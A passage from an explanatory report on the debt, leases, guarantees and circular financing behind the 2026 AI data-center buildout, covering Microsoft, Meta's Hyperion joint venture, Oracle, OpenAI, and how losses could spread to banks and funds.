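| Oracle | 288 | August 31, 2026 | September 2026 to May 2029 |
| Alphabet and Amazon together | Up to about 331 | September 30, 2026 | |
| Total | About 1,304 | Latest filings in late November | |

*Meta's figure applies its 27.5% growth from July to September to its June total. The figure for Alphabet and Amazon is what remains of the five-company total, and it is too high by however much Microsoft's leases have grown since June.*

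The Microsoft figure comes from The Standard's *Microsoft cloud forecast beats estimates driven by AI*, and Oracle's from EconoTimes' *Oracle Reports $288 Billion in Future Lease Commitments Amid Cash Flow Gap* (2026). Alphabet's leases grew fastest in the latest quarter, by 53.2%, according to Sean.

These commitments have grown much faster than bond debt. In March, Bloomberg's *Microsoft, Meta Fuel $700 Billion Boom in Data Center Leases* (2026) put the total for the largest cloud companies at just over $700 billion, and the total nearly doubled in about eight months. Microsoft had $92.7 billion of such leases in June 2025 and more than three times as much a year later. Meta had $182.9 billion in March 2026 and $279 billion in June. In July it signed another $68 billion in leases with terms of 18 to 20 years, according to the technology news site BTW Media.

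Oracle has less time than the others before its leases begin. If they ran for 15 years and its interest rate were 6%, Oracle would add about $187 billion of liabilities by May 2029, more than all its borrowings in August. The rent would average $19 billion a year, compared with the $32 billion its operations brought in during fiscal 2026. Oracle is relying on OpenAI to cover much of the rent.

### How Microsoft's capex plan fell without a cut in spending

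Once a lease begins, its classification can affect a company's reported spending. ASC 842 divides leases into finance leases, which resemble buying the building with a loan, and operating leases, which resemble ordinary renting. Both create a liability on the balance sheet, but Microsoft counts finance leases, but not operating leases, in its capex.

A lease counts as a finance lease if it lasts for most of the building's remaining life, which companies commonly take to mean at least 75%. In July 2026, Microsoft raised its assumed life for a data center from 15 years to 25. A 15-year lease on a new building now covers 60% of that life instead of all of it, so it can count as an operating lease unless it meets another finance-lease test. Under the 75% test alone, the change affects leases of roughly 11 to 19 years on new buildings.

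As a result, Microsoft lowered its capex forecast for calendar 2026 from about $190 billion to $175 billion. Chief financial officer Amy Hood said the company's expectations were otherwise unchanged, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Extends Data Center Lifespans to Soften AI Buildout Costs*.

Microsoft explained the change openly, and 25 years is a reasonable life for a building, though not for the chips inside it. The company will still pay rent on those buildings, but an investor who saw only the two totals could think it had cut its investment by $15 billion. Operating rent comes out of operating cash flow, whereas principal repayments on a finance lease count as financing, so the change could reduce Microsoft's reported free cash flow in later years.

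### How Meta financed Hyperion

Meta's Hyperion campus in Richland Parish, Louisiana, is the best-known data center financed through an SPV. In October 2025, Meta and funds managed by Blue Owl formed a joint venture to build it. The buildings and their power, cooling and network equipment would cost about $27 billion, not counting the chips.

| Term | Hyperion |
|---|---|
| Ownership | Blue Owl's funds 80%, Meta 20% |
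| Money raised by Blue Owl's vehicle | More than $27 billion of bonds and about $2.5 billion of equity |
| Bonds | 6.58% coupon, due in 2049, rated A+ by S&P |
| Spread when sold | 225 basis points |
| Lease | Four years, with options for Meta to extend |
| Guarantee | Meta covers part of any loss of value, up to a cap, during the first 16 years of operation |

Meta contributed land and half-built facilities to the joint venture. Blue Owl's funds put in about $7 billion in cash at the start, and Meta took out about $3 billion. The deal therefore gave Meta cash immediately and spared it most of the later construction costs.

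Blue Owl's 80% share of the building costs is $21.6 billion, and the bonds raised more than that. Much of the excess probably pays interest until rent starts, which Meta expected in 2029. Interest on $27 billion at 6.58% is about $1.8 billion a year.

Bondholders depend on Meta even though Meta did not sell the bonds. S&P rated the bonds A+, one step below Meta's own debt, presumably because it expected Meta either to keep renting the campus or to pay under the guarantee. The vehicle that sold them, with $2.5 billion of equity and an unfinished campus, could hardly have earned that rating by itself.

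This arrangement costs more than ordinary borrowing. In the same month, Meta sold its own 30-year bonds at a spread of 98 basis points. The extra 127 basis points on $27 billion come to about $340 million a year, and Meta presumably pays much of that through its rent. In return, it can leave after four years and keeps the bonds off its balance sheet.

### Why Meta does not consolidate the joint venture

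A company normally adds the debts of any business it controls to its own balance sheet, which accountants call consolidation. A company usually controls a business if it owns more than half of the votes. But it can also control a business through contracts, even if it owns little or none of it.

Enron, an American energy company that went bankrupt in 2001, had used vehicles with very little outside money to keep debts off its accounts. US standard setters responded in 2003 with stricter rules for variable interest entities (VIEs). A typical VIE has too little equity to finance itself without further support, such as a guarantee. Under the current standard, ASC 810, a company must consolidate a VIE if it meets two conditions:

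- It has the power to direct the activities that most affect how well the VIE does.
- It must absorb losses, or has a right to gains, that could be significant to the VIE.

Meta treats the joint venture as a VIE and says it does not have the power described in the first condition. It would struggle to argue that it does not meet the second condition, because it owns a fifth of the venture and has guaranteed part of the campus's value.

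A fair argument for Meta's position is that Blue Owl's funds own 80%, and a majority owner would normally decide whether to refinance the campus, sell it or find a new tenant. Those decisions would matter most if Meta left.

The argument against keeping the campus off Meta's balance sheet is that Blue Owl's decisions hardly matter while Meta stays. Meta manages the construction, runs the property and uses the whole campus. It also decides every few years whether to renew its lease, which probably affects the campus's value more than anything Blue Owl does. ASC 810, the accounting standard for consolidation, leaves this to judgment, so two careful accountants could disagree without breaking the rules.

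The four-year lease also reduces the liability Meta records. A tenant counts an optional renewal as part of the lease only if it is "reasonably certain" to renew. Suppose Meta's rent were $2.47 billion a year, enough to repay $27 billion over 20 years at 6.58%. When the lease began, Meta would record a liability of $8.4 billion if it counted only the first four years, or $27 billion if it counted all 20.

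Similarly, a tenant's lease liability includes only the part of a residual value guarantee that the tenant will probably have to pay. Meta can therefore keep the liability low if it is not reasonably certain to stay and is unlikely to owe much if it leaves. Both can be true if other tenants would want the campus, but they are hard to reconcile if few companies could use so large a site in rural Louisiana.

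### Who loses if Meta leaves early

A residual value guarantee is a promise that a property will be worth at least a certain amount when the tenant leaves. If Meta ends a lease or declines to renew it during the first 16 years, and the campus is then worth less than the guaranteed amount, Meta owes the joint venture a cash payment up to a cap.

Suppose Meta leaves after four years. On the repayment schedule above, the bondholders would still be owed about $24 billion. Suppose also that the guarantee covers the amount by which that debt exceeds the value of the campus, up to $15 billion.

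| Value of the campus | Meta pays | Bondholders lose |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0 | 0 |
| 18 | 6 | 0 |
| 9 | 15 | 0 |
| 5 | 15 | 4 |

*Billions of dollars. The repayment schedule and the cap are assumptions.*

The joint venture's owners lose first, and in every row their equity, including Meta's 20%, is worth nothing. Meta loses next, through the guarantee. Bondholders lose only if the campus has lost most of its value, and with a cap of $24 billion or more, Meta would bear their entire loss.

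The guarantee also makes leaving less attractive. If the campus were worth $9 billion, Meta could pay $15 billion to leave or about $10 billion in rent to stay another four years. By then the debt would have fallen to $20 billion, so leaving would probably cost less. Meta would usually do better to renew, even if it had little use for the buildings.

A four-year lease therefore gives Meta less freedom than it appears to. Meta can leave with little harm to anyone if other companies want the campus. But it would most want to leave during a glut of data centers, when the guarantee could cost it more than the rent.

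Bondholders have less protection after 16 years, when the guarantee expires and $8.4 billion of debt remains under the assumed schedule. Repayment would then depend on Meta renewing its lease once more or on the value of a campus with aging power and cooling equipment.

### Guarantees and orders for equipment

Hyperscalers also guarantee rent on data centers that other companies use. Alphabet had guaranteed $48.0 billion of this rent by September 30, up from $16.9 billion in December (Sean, 2026, *Alphabet's data center backstops nearly triple to $48B*). It had promised to guarantee another $27.7 billion. These guarantees let lenders finance a building for a small AI company as if Google were the tenant.

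Alphabet pays only if the tenant defaults, and it then gets the use of the building. This is much better than paying another company's debts and receiving nothing. But several tenants could default at once during an AI slump, when Alphabet might have spare buildings of its own.

Companies also promise to buy chips, electricity and computing power in future years. Sean's *Purchase Commitments, Explained* (2026) notes that these contracts stay off the balance sheet until the supplier delivers, and that the big buyers count them differently.

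At Meta these promises are larger than the leases. Meta's *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026), a note to its first-quarter accounts, lists $237.7 billion of contracts it could not cancel, mostly for other companies' cloud capacity, servers, network equipment and data centers. *Meta books reserve for $25bn New Mexico penalty, quarterly filing shows* (Rijo, 2026) puts the figure at $454.5 billion by September. Adding about $356 billion of leases brings Meta's promised future payments to roughly $810 billion.

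Some of Meta's other commitments are harder to value. It may have to buy up to $14.7 billion of cloud capacity over five years, but less if the supplier finds other customers. It has also agreed to buy renewable energy for up to 25 years with no minimum amount, so the total excludes that spending. Commitments can also tie up cash well before they become debts. One purchase contract required Meta to set aside $5 billion of its investments until it met its obligations.

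### The Bank of England's $4 trillion

In November the Bank of England estimated hyperscalers' total potential exposure at slightly more than $4 trillion. This includes debt already issued, leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup facilities, under which a company promises to provide money if a project needs it (EconoTimes, *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure*, 2026). *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (Faisal, 2026) lists the companies as Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX.

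EconoTimes reported that US Federal Reserve data show more than $1 trillion of leases yet to begin and more than $2 trillion of guarantees and contract commitments. If the two central banks count in the same way, debt makes up less than a quarter of the $4 trillion.

In July, the Japanese newspaper Nikkei published a lower count, which excluded SpaceX. According to Telecompaper's *AI investment pushes hidden liabilities at US tech giants*, Nikkei found $1.65 trillion of off-balance-sheet liabilities at five companies and about $1.35 trillion of reported debt, or about $3 trillion in total. New contracts could explain much of the difference, since Meta's leases and purchase commitments alone grew by about $390 billion between March and September.

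The $4 trillion probably overstates what the companies owe as a group. Most of the commitments are undiscounted, so a dollar due in 2045 counts as much as a dollar due next month. The total also includes guarantees, most of which may never cost anything. And some commitments may pay for others. If Meta buys computing power from Oracle, for instance, Meta's purchase commitment helps pay Oracle's rent, but a simple sum counts both. The total is also not a forecast of losses or a debt that anyone can demand today.

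But the $4 trillion leaves out contracts the companies have yet to sign, and they will also need chips for the buildings they rent. EconoTimes' *S&P Has Not Estimated Additional Hyperscaler AI Debt Exposure* (2026) reported an S&P forecast that the same six companies may spend more than $7 trillion on AI and data centers from 2025 to 2030.

### How leases change debt relative to earnings

Suppose a company has $100 billion of ordinary debt and annual EBITDA of $40 billion, so its debt is 2.5 times EBITDA. It then signs the 15-year leases described earlier, with total payments of $100 billion and a present value of $65 billion.

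| What the ratio counts | Debt and leases | Earnings before rent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary debt only | 100 | 40 | 2.5 |
| Leases at present value, data centers not open | 165 | 40 | 4.1 |
| Leases at full value, data centers not open | 200 | 40 | 5.0 |
| Data centers open and earning 15 a year | 165 | 55 | 3.0 |
| Data centers open and earning 5 a year | 165 | 45 | 3.7 |

*Billions of dollars, except the ratio. The example leaves out the cost of chips.*

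The same company can look safe or badly overstretched, depending on which debt ratio is used. The fairest ratio depends on how full the data centers will be, which nobody knows when the company takes on the obligations.

Rent is about $6.7 billion a year. If the data centers earn $15 billion a year before rent, the company keeps $8.3 billion. If they earn $5 billion, it loses $1.7 billion a year and may have to bear that loss until the leases end.

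Adding Oracle's leases, at their assumed present value of $187 billion, to its August debt would raise its ratio from 4.3 to roughly 10, close to Dubitsky's 9.3. The leases matter more than the bonds for Oracle. Microsoft has similar lease commitments but far higher earnings to pay them from.

### Whether the accounting hides leverage

Stanciuc (2026), in *Big Tech is hiding $1.65tn in off-balance-sheet AI debt*, reported Nikkei's count of these liabilities and compared the companies' methods to Enron's, but noted that they are legal. Nikkei found that the liabilities had grown eightfold in about four years and had overtaken reported debt, so balance sheets showed less than half of what the companies had promised to pay.

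The comparison with Enron goes too far, because the hyperscalers publish their lease totals every quarter, whereas Enron misled investors about what its vehicles owed and who would bear their losses. Nikkei and the Bank of England added up the hyperscalers' published totals. Prospective lenders to Meta can see that it has promised hundreds of billions of dollars in rent.

Their disclosures are often too brief to be very useful, though. Amazon divides its unstarted leases by year, according to Sean, so investors can see roughly when the payments fall due. BTW Media noted that Microsoft has not published how much will begin each year, the landlords, the locations or how much depends on conditions. With $329 billion of leases, it matters a great deal whether most begin in 2027 or 2033.

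Mark Habib, S&P's global head for digital infrastructure, said on October 19 that hyperscalers may carry more AI debt than public information shows, according to EconoTimes' *S&P Executive Says Hyperscalers May Carry More AI Debt Than Is Visible* (2026). He was particularly concerned about obligations connected with data centers and smaller AI companies, and S&P had not estimated how large these obligations were. The companies' defenders can also point out that rating agencies look beyond the balance sheet, and S&P did know about Oracle's commitments when it lowered the rating in July. But Habib's statement is strong evidence that ratings don't account for everything, since S&P has a commercial interest in seeming thorough.

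The best defense of keeping these obligations off Meta's balance sheet is that outside investors knowingly took some of the risk. Hyperion's bondholders are large institutions, and they demanded more than twice the spread on Meta's own bonds. They would probably have accepted less if they had thought Meta would cover every loss, though part of the extra spread pays them for holding bonds that are harder to sell. Blue Owl's funds could lose their whole investment. But the Hyperion bonds' A+ rating suggests that Meta still bears most of the risk.

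Anyone can look up the leases, so "hidden" describes them poorly. The word fits the guarantees and joint ventures better, because their cost to the technology company depends on caps and conditions that outsiders often cannot see. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque." EconoTimes reports that the Bank thinks SPVs and joint ventures can obscure who bears the risk.

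Central banks responded in 2026 mainly by measuring the problem. The Federal Reserve published its data on leases and guarantees, and the Bank of England made its $4 trillion estimate. The Bank is also running an exercise on how private-market investors and their lenders would behave in a severe downturn. It plans an update in early 2027 and a full report in the second quarter, according to EconoTimes. None of this changes how companies record a lease or decide whether to consolidate an SPV. Most of the obligations will reach balance sheets only as the buildings open, which should happen by mid-2029 at Oracle and could take until 2036 at Meta.

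## How losses at one borrower could reach others

OpenAI links most of the borrowers that worried investors in autumn 2026. It accounts for nearly half of Oracle's backlog and about a quarter of SoftBank's investments. It would use the New Mexico campus, and it rents computing power from CoreWeave. These companies can probably manage their debts if OpenAI pays its bills and keeps its value, but otherwise they would all lose money at the same time.

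### OpenAI's revenue, losses and commitments

OpenAI's annualized revenue, the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve, was about $50 billion at the end of November. That was roughly unchanged from two months earlier and almost 20% below what the company had expected for the fourth quarter, according to 凤凰网's summary of a Wall Street Journal report. OpenAI had started the year at $20 billion. At its average growth rate from January to September, it would have reached about $61 billion by the end of November, so its plan seems to have assumed that this growth rate would continue.

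凤凰网 blamed the stall mainly on a lukewarm reception for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models, but OpenAI released them only in mid-November, so that can't explain all of it. Two flat months also don't prove that growth is over. OpenAI describes itself as "rapidly growing," according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026).

In September many news outlets put OpenAI's annualized revenue at $70 billion, which included everything customers paid for its models through cloud partners. If a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use an OpenAI model and the company passes on $20, the $70 billion figure includes the $100, while the $50 billion figure includes only the $20. Anthropic counts its partners' sales in full, so the higher figure is fairer for comparing the two companies. But OpenAI can pay Oracle only with money it receives, so the lower figure should matter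 more to lenders.

OpenAI spends about twice what it earns. From July to September it took in $10 billion and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026).

OpenAI also has contracts with Oracle worth roughly $300 billion, and late in 2025 it agreed to buy another $250 billion of computing power from Microsoft and $38 billion from Amazon. These commitments total nearly $590 billion, almost twelve times its annualized revenue, before subtracting whatever it has since paid Microsoft and Amazon.

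Oracle expects half of its backlog to become revenue within 36 months. If OpenAI's part follows the same schedule, OpenAI will owe Oracle an average of about $50 billion a year, as much as its entire revenue at the November rate. OpenAI could not afford these payments at its present size, but they probably start lower and rise, which gives it some time to grow.

OpenAI depends on investors until it grows. It is trying to raise at least $30 billion, which would cover about eight months of losses at the July to September rate. According to 袁, it had hoped to finish before Anthropic listed its shares, which investors expected in mid-November, but it was still negotiating in early December. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has confirmed that OpenAI will not list its shares in 2026. Without a listing, OpenAI must keep raising money from a small number of large investors, who can hold out for a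 lower price, and SoftBank still has no easy way to sell its stake.

### How circular financing works

In circular financing, an investor or supplier gives money to a company, which then pays some of it back as a customer. For example, SoftBank paid OpenAI $10 billion for new shares on October 1. OpenAI has signed a 20-year lease on the campus SoftBank is developing in Ohio, so part of that money could return to SoftBank as rent. SoftBank can use the lease to persuade lenders to finance the campus, and it has already borrowed $10 billion against its OpenAI shares.

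If the rent were $1 billion a year, SoftBank's October payment alone would cover ten years of it. During that time, OpenAI, the campus's tenant, would always pay on time, even if it never earned enough from its own customers to afford the rent.

This can be proper and even sensible. Carmakers, for example, have long lent money to people who buy their cars. The arrangement works if outside customers, both people and businesses, eventually pay enough to use OpenAI's products. If they pay too little, SoftBank loses money as both an investor and a landlord.

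Chipmakers have similar arrangements. Nvidia owns part of CoreWeave, which borrows to buy chips that it rents out. According to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026), the Federal Reserve found that chipmakers also often guarantee the future value of their chips, which helps customers borrow to buy them. Suppose a small cloud company borrows $8 billion to buy chips, and the chipmaker guarantees that they will be worth at least $4 billion in three years. If the company then defaults and the chips sell for only $2 billion, the chipmaker owes the lender $2 billion. It would probably have to pay during a chip glut, when its own sales were falling.

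The International Monetary Fund (IMF) examined 14 circular deals made since 2023, which involved about $300 billion of equity investment and $650 billion of debt in exchange for $1.4 trillion of promised future revenue (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026, *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*). The deals provided 68 cents of financing for each dollar of promised revenue, which means that many of these customers could not have made their promises without that financing. The share of revenue that is recycled is not necessarily 68%, because companies also spend the money on staff and other suppliers.

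If a company at the center of such a deal got into trouble, its suppliers would expect less revenue and its investors would mark down their shares. Both would weaken the debt that the deals had supported. A more immediate problem, raised in the European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026), is that circular financing makes it hard to tell how much demand would remain without it.

### If OpenAI paid Oracle late

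Suppose OpenAI owes Oracle $50 billion in a year and pays only part of it. Oracle would still have to pay for the buildings it rents and the chips it has bought. It had $37.1 billion of cash and securities at the end of August.

| OpenAI pays | Oracle's lost revenue per year (billions of dollars) | Time until the loss uses up Oracle's August cash |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10 | 3 years and 8 months |
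| 50% | 25 | 18 months |
| Nothing | 50 | 9 months |

*Assumes that Oracle cuts no costs, finds no other customers and needs the cash for nothing else.*

Oracle could therefore absorb a modest shortfall for a while, though it already needs to raise tens of billions of dollars this fiscal year. It could also stop ordering chips for OpenAI. Since chips and other equipment make up half or more of a data center's cost, this would save a lot of money but shift much of the loss to chipmakers.

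Oracle's best protection is other customers. Nearly all its AI chips were in use in September, and Anthropic needs far more computing power than it has. Anthropic spent almost $9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, and has reportedly signed agreements for more than $600 billion over the coming years. If OpenAI is losing business to Anthropic, total demand for chips may hardly change. Oracle could then rent the same machines to Anthropic, perhaps after they sit idle for a few months.

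This would not work if demand for AI fell across the industry. Anthropic has already committed by contract to other suppliers, and it also relies on rapid growth to pay them. Oracle would then be trying to rent out chips at the same time as CoreWeave and every other cloud company with spare capacity.

The next payment in the chain is Oracle's rent, which Oracle owes whether or not OpenAI has paid it. Oracle reportedly cannot end its lease on the New Mexico campus under any circumstances, and the force majeure notice postpones only part of the rent. The landlord's lenders would lose money only if Oracle itself could not pay, so this lease would probably stop a modest loss from spreading further.

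If Oracle defaulted, lenders could take over the campus and look for another tenant. Suppose the finished campus sold for $12 billion. Blue Owl would lose its $3 billion of equity, and the banks would lose $6 billion of the $18 billion they lent. Split equally among 20 banks, the loss would be $300 million each, which a large bank could cover from its profits. But the campus might sell for less, because Oracle has agreed to $288 billion of leases that have not begun, and its default would leave many landlords looking for tenants at once.

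SoftBank would take a loss as soon as OpenAI's valuation fell, even if OpenAI never missed a payment. If OpenAI sold new shares at half the valuation SoftBank now uses, the value of SoftBank's investments would fall by about $55 billion. Its loan-to-value ratio would rise from about 17.7% to 20%, still below the 25% ceiling in its policy. SoftBank also has enough cash to avoid selling shares immediately.

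SoftBank would have much less financial flexibility if shares of Arm, its chip designer, fell at the same time. It might then sell Arm shares to repay debt, pushing their price down further. It would also be less able to invest in OpenAI again, and OpenAI would lose one of the investors whose money helps it pay Oracle.

Bad news about one borrower reaches others much faster through market prices than through missed payments. No one had missed a payment when OpenAI's lower revenue figure came out in October, but that day the Nasdaq-100 fell 1.4%, Oracle more than 5% and CoreWeave almost 8%, according to 凤凰网. A company that has to borrow in such a week pays more, even if the worry turns out to be wrong.

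The Straits Times carried a stronger warning from Mark Malek of Siebert Financial, who said trouble with Oracle's debt "could trigger contagion" across AI finance. Recent events partly support him. Oracle's September warning to its New Mexico landlord widened spreads on bonds for other data centers that Oracle had agreed to rent. But Microsoft's $25 billion bond sale, which Atkins reported at the end of October, still went well. Lenders have so far distinguished between weak and strong borrowers.

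### Who holds the debt

Spreading debt among many lenders makes one loss less likely to ruin any of them. But some lenders can wait for a troubled borrower to recover, while others have to sell.

| Holder | What it mostly holds | What could force it to sell or cut lending |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | Construction loans, credit lines and loans to private funds | Losses that reduce their capital |
| Investment-grade bond funds | Hyperscalers' bonds | Withdrawals, or a downgrade to junk |
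| High-yield bond funds | Bonds of neoclouds and riskier projects | Withdrawals |
| Life insurers and pension funds | Long-term bonds and private loans | Sudden demands for cash on their derivatives |
| Private credit funds | Loans to developers and project companies | Withdrawals, or borrowers drawing on promised credit |

Investment-grade technology companies have sold most of the new AI debt, but some of the riskier debt comes from developers that borrow against a hyperscaler's lease. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the Federal Reserve found this riskier debt mainly at high-yield bond funds, life insurers and private lenders. The private lenders include business development companies, which lend to businesses and often sell shares to the public.

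Bond funds are the most likely to sell quickly because many let investors withdraw money on any day. If enough people leave a high-yield fund after CoreWeave's bonds fall, the manager has to sell holdings, perhaps including the bonds of a sound company unrelated to AI. A life insurer can usually wait, since it knows roughly when it will have to pay claims. But the Federal Reserve also found that borrowing by the largest life insurers was historically high relative to their capital, which leaves them less able to absorb losses.

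Many private credit funds limit withdrawals, so they rarely have to sell loans at a bad price. But they can run short of cash when borrowers draw on credit the funds promised earlier. Suppose a fund has $500 million of cash and has promised $1 billion of credit to developers. In a panic, the developers may all draw the full amount while they still can. The fund would have to borrow the other $500 million or stop lending to anyone else. Vamvakidis and Wu warn that this could cut off credit to the companies that need it most.

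Private funds were already under some pressure in November. *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), a Chinese summary of the Federal Reserve's findings, reported that the prices of business development companies had fallen, funds were still restricting withdrawals, and investors were taking out more than they put in.

Banks have the largest known exposure. The Federal Reserve found that the biggest American banks had close to $1 trillion at risk in AI finance, including their business with large technology companies, developers, project companies, private credit funds and utilities. If borrowers defaulted on a tenth of it and the banks recovered 40% of the defaulted amount, they would lose $60 billion. In the Federal Reserve's 2025 stress test, 22 large banks had enough capital to survive more than $550 billion of hypothetical losses. But an AI bust would probably come with other losses, and some banks would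 lose much more than others.

Banks also lend to the funds that compete with them. In the United States, loans to nonbank lenders and investors grew 18% in 2026, and bank exposures to private equity and private credit grew 30%. These IMF figures come from the World Socialist Web Site's *IMF report details a financial system with rising risks and vulnerabilities* (2026), which is hostile to the capitalist financial system but quotes the IMF's findings at length.

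When a bank lends to a private credit fund, the fund's investors take losses before the bank does. If a fund makes $10 billion of loans with $6 billion from investors and $4 billion from a bank, the loans must lose 60% of their value before the bank loses anything. The IMF therefore found that these exposures did not seem to threaten the whole system on their own, but could cause meaningful losses under severe stress. The bank might also lend directly to the data centers the fund finances, which would make its total exposure to them larger than either set of loans alone.

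Ordinary savers own some of the debt too. AI-related borrowers accounted for about 31% of the investment-grade bonds sold by nonfinancial companies in 2026, up from less than 6% in 2023, Lichtenberg reports. A pension fund that buys a share of every new bond therefore acquires a lot of AI debt, whatever its managers think of AI.

### Why trading in credit default swaps rose

Average weekly trading in credit default swaps (CDS) on a group of companies that includes Oracle, SpaceX, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Broadcom and Nvidia rose from less than $2 billion in July to more than $9 billion by September, according to Morgan Stanley figures in 袁's article. Some buyers had no bonds to protect. Managers of stock funds and mixed funds bought CDS because they expected the swaps to gain value if AI shares fell.

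Such a fund could have profited without Oracle coming close to default. Suppose it bought five-year protection on $100 million of Oracle debt at 200 basis points in mid-September. It would have paid about $330,000 over the next two months. By November 12 the price was around 300 basis points, and the fund could have sold its contract for a gain of roughly $4 million.

There was also more debt to insure. By 袁's October report, AI companies had borrowed about $466 billion in 2026, compared with $101 billion in the same period of 2025. Banks with more construction loans would have bought more protection even if their opinion of each borrower had stayed the same.

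CDS trading volume alone doesn't show pessimism, because every CDS has a seller as well as a buyer. A single hedge can also create several trades if a dealer sells protection and then buys the same protection from someone else. Prices are better evidence. In October, CoreWeave's CDS passed 1,100 basis points while some of its bonds yielded around 16%. Because prices in the two markets were so closely aligned, hedging cannot be the main cause, and lenders did fear that CoreWeave would default.

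CDS also change who would bear the loss. If Oracle defaulted, a bank that had bought protection could recover its loss from the seller, but only if the seller could pay. In 2008 the US government had to rescue the insurer AIG because it had sold so much protection on mortgage debt. The weekly figures do not identify the sellers or show how much protection they still owe, so they cannot rule out a similar problem on a smaller scale.

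### What central banks and the IMF concluded

The IMF became more worried during 2026. In April it wrote that the effect of circular financing on financial stability "appears modest currently." In October it named a market correction driven by AI as one of three main risks, alongside cyberattacks and a sharper rise in government bond yields.

The IMF also tested how banks around the world would fare in a severe downturn. They were resilient overall, but banks with 22% of global banking assets ended up with less capital than regulators require, up from 18% in the previous year's test. Such a bank may still own more than it owes, but it would normally have to raise money, stop paying dividends or lend less. If all these banks cut their lending, losses that began in data centers could affect borrowers outside that business.

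The 22% comes from an adverse scenario that combines several kinds of trouble, so it is not a forecast of what AI alone could do to banks. The IMF separately concluded that the banking system as a whole would keep enough capital in an "AI-led correction scenario."

On November 13 the Federal Reserve published its first close study of borrowing for data centers. According to EconoTimes, the Fed called the banking system sound and resilient but warned that fast-growing debt and complicated financing could create weaknesses. It was particularly concerned that large technology companies might absorb the losses of weaker ones through guarantees and equity stakes that the large companies' balance sheets do not fully reflect. This would protect the weaker companies' lenders at the expense of the large companies' lenders.

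Investors and bankers shared the concern. In September and October, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked 23 people at banks, funds and similar firms about the main risks over the next 12 to 18 months. Twenty named AI, up from 10 of the 20 people it asked in the spring. The sample is small, and the answers were not all about debt. According to 樊, people also worried about high share prices and cyberattacks that use AI.

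Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr, speaking in Milan on November 16, argued that secrecy could make a selloff worse because "it is hard to know where risk resides," as Lichtenberg reported. Investors who know that some fund holds the bad loans, but not which one, may avoid all of them. The same day, the Federal Reserve's chairman, Kevin Warsh, said its staff had begun modeling possible futures for AI, including a growth boom and a disappointment.

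The Bank of England similarly judged on November 26 that the growing connections in AI finance made it increasingly likely that stress in one area would spread to another. But it found that spillovers between markets had been limited during the volatile months since July. It was most worried about several problems happening at once, such as a fall in AI shares while governments and households were already struggling with high interest rates.

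### The case that losses would stay contained

The best reason to expect limited damage is that the largest borrowers are also the richest. By Brill's count, their EBITDA has grown almost as fast as their debts since 2024. Amazon or Microsoft could lose its whole investment in one data center and still pay its lenders. Lenders so far see little danger among companies outside AI. In November, spreads on corporate bonds were below their long-run median, and spreads on junk bonds had risen only slightly.

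Lenders have also become more careful. Brill writes that they now prefer finished buildings, faster repayment and stronger leases. These terms make new loans safer than the ones they replace, but they don't make banks' existing loans any safer, and they make it harder for a half-finished project to raise the rest of its money.

October's selloff offers some support for this case. CoreWeave's bonds collapsed and Oracle's shares fell sharply, yet no important lender failed and strong companies continued to borrow. But it was a fairly mild test, because neither company defaulted and OpenAI kept paying. Low spreads also offer only limited reassurance. They were low in early 2007, before the worst of the financial crisis in autumn 2008, because lenders had not yet understood how much they could lose.

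A single late payment by OpenAI would therefore probably do most of its damage at Oracle. A general loss of faith in AI would be much more dangerous, because OpenAI would struggle to find investors just as Oracle needed new customers and SoftBank needed buyers for its shares. Even then, neoclouds, developers and the funds that lend to them would probably lose much more than the big banks.

The closest precedent is the telecoms bust of 2000 to 2002, a comparison the Federal Reserve also makes. Telephone and internet companies had borrowed heavily to lay fiber-optic cable for traffic that took years to arrive. Some suppliers lent their customers the money to buy equipment, and by 2000 Lucent, a large American equipment maker, had promised $8.1 billion of such financing. The Nasdaq fell 78% between March 2000 and October 2002. WorldCom, a telephone company that had also falsified its accounts,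 went bankrupt in July 2002 owing about $41 billion, or roughly $75 billion in 2026 money. Shareholders and bondholders lost heavily, but the big American banks survived and the recession of 2001 was short. Hyperscalers are in better shape than most telecoms companies were, because they paid for most of their construction from their own cash until 2026. But the amounts are larger this time. Oracle alone owes about two-thirds more than WorldCom did, after inflation, and according to 樊 the pace of investment may soon exceed that of the 1990s. The cables also stayed useful for decades, so whoever bought them cheaply could wait for demand to catch up, whereas an AI chip may be worth very little after six years.

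Governments and central banks would also find it harder to limit the damage. The Federal Reserve cut its interest rate from 6.5% to 1% between January 2001 and June 2003, but in autumn 2026 inflation was high enough that traders expected it to raise rates. Vamvakidis and Wu warn that high public debt also leaves less room for government spending. They want regulators to act before a crisis, for example by requiring banks to hold more capital against loans to AI companies and private credit funds, and by limiting how much each bank can lend them.
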